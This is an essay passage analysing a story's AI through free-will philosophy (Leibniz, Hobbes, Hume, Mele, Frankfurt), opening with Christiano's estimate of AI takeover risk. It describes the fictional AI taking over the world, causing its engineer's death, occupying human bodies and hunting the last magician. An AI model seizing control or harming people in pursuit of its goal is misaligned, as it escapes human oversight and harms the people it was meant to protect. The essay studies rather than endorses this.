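*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By this he means that AI systems would be pursuing goals and running the world as humans do today, and that a person would have no more hope of stopping them than of stopping the US military. Crosshill's AI has taken over in this sense long before it meets the last magician, even though its goal was to look after people. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

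### Is the AI free?

Tilton calls the AI "the entity the most unfree" in its deterministic universe. Determinism alone cannot justify "most", because if earlier events fix everything, they fix a shopkeeper's actions as firmly as the AI's. Something else about the AI would have to make it less free than everyone around it.

Her remark that the AI creates the best of all possible worlds suggests one answer. The phrase comes from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who believed that God had chosen the best world he could have made. Critics objected that a perfectly wise and good God could not have chosen any other. Leibniz replied that God's reasons inclined him to the best world without making the choice necessary. The AI faces the same objection, because whenever it can work out which action best serves the directive, it has only one option, while people with muddled aims and poor information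 at least feel that they have several.

Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true, would deny that this makes the AI unfree. For Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wants. A locked door makes a prisoner unfree whether or not his wishes are determined. By this standard, the AI is the freest being in the story until magicians start to obstruct it, and the people whose bodies it uses as sleeves are the least free.

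People get their first desires from genes, parents and accidents, not by choice, and most compatibilists do not think this makes them unfree. But somebody else deliberately chose what the AI wants, and that may be a stronger objection to calling it free. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who knows the laws and exact state of a deterministic universe. She creates a fertilized egg because she has calculated that the adult it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. The adult performs it for his own reasons and nobody hinders him, yet many people hesitate to call him free.

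Unlike the goddess in Mele's case, the engineer gave the AI a general aim, presumably without foreseeing that its pursuit would begin with the engineer's own death. Ordinary people in the AI's world are closer to Mele's case, because the AI can predict them and arranges their circumstances to get the results it wants. By this comparison, the AI is freer than the people in its care, which is the opposite of Tilton's view.

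Harry Frankfurt offered a stricter test, which depends on whether agents want to have the desires that move them. By this test, an addict who hates his craving does not act of his own free will when he gives in. The AI would probably pass with respect to its directive, but too easily. It would decide whether to keep wanting to protect humanity by considering what would protect humanity, and the answer would nearly always be yes. Omohundro's chess robot would approve of its desire to play chess for the same reason. If any goal would lead an agent to approve of it, that approval is weak evidence of freedom.

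The AI's pain is a better test case. If the AI concluded that humanity was safer with the last magician alive, but hunted her anyway because it couldn't bear not to know, it would resemble the reluctant addict, and Frankfurt could agree with Tilton that it is unfree. If it could stop when the directive gave it a reason to, it would be free by Frankfurt's standard and responsible for the killing it does.

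Foreseeing its own choices need not make the AI unfree either. An honest person may know in advance that she will return a lost wallet, but knowing this does not force her to return it. Her prediction is right because it takes her reasons into account. The AI also cannot predict all its own decisions, since no predictor inside the universe can, so it must sometimes deliberate without knowing what it will decide. Foresight would make the AI unfree only if it saw itself doing something it rejected and could not use that knowledge to stop itself.

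If the AI captured the magic, it would gain the power to choose how coins fall, but its directive would still determine which side it chose.
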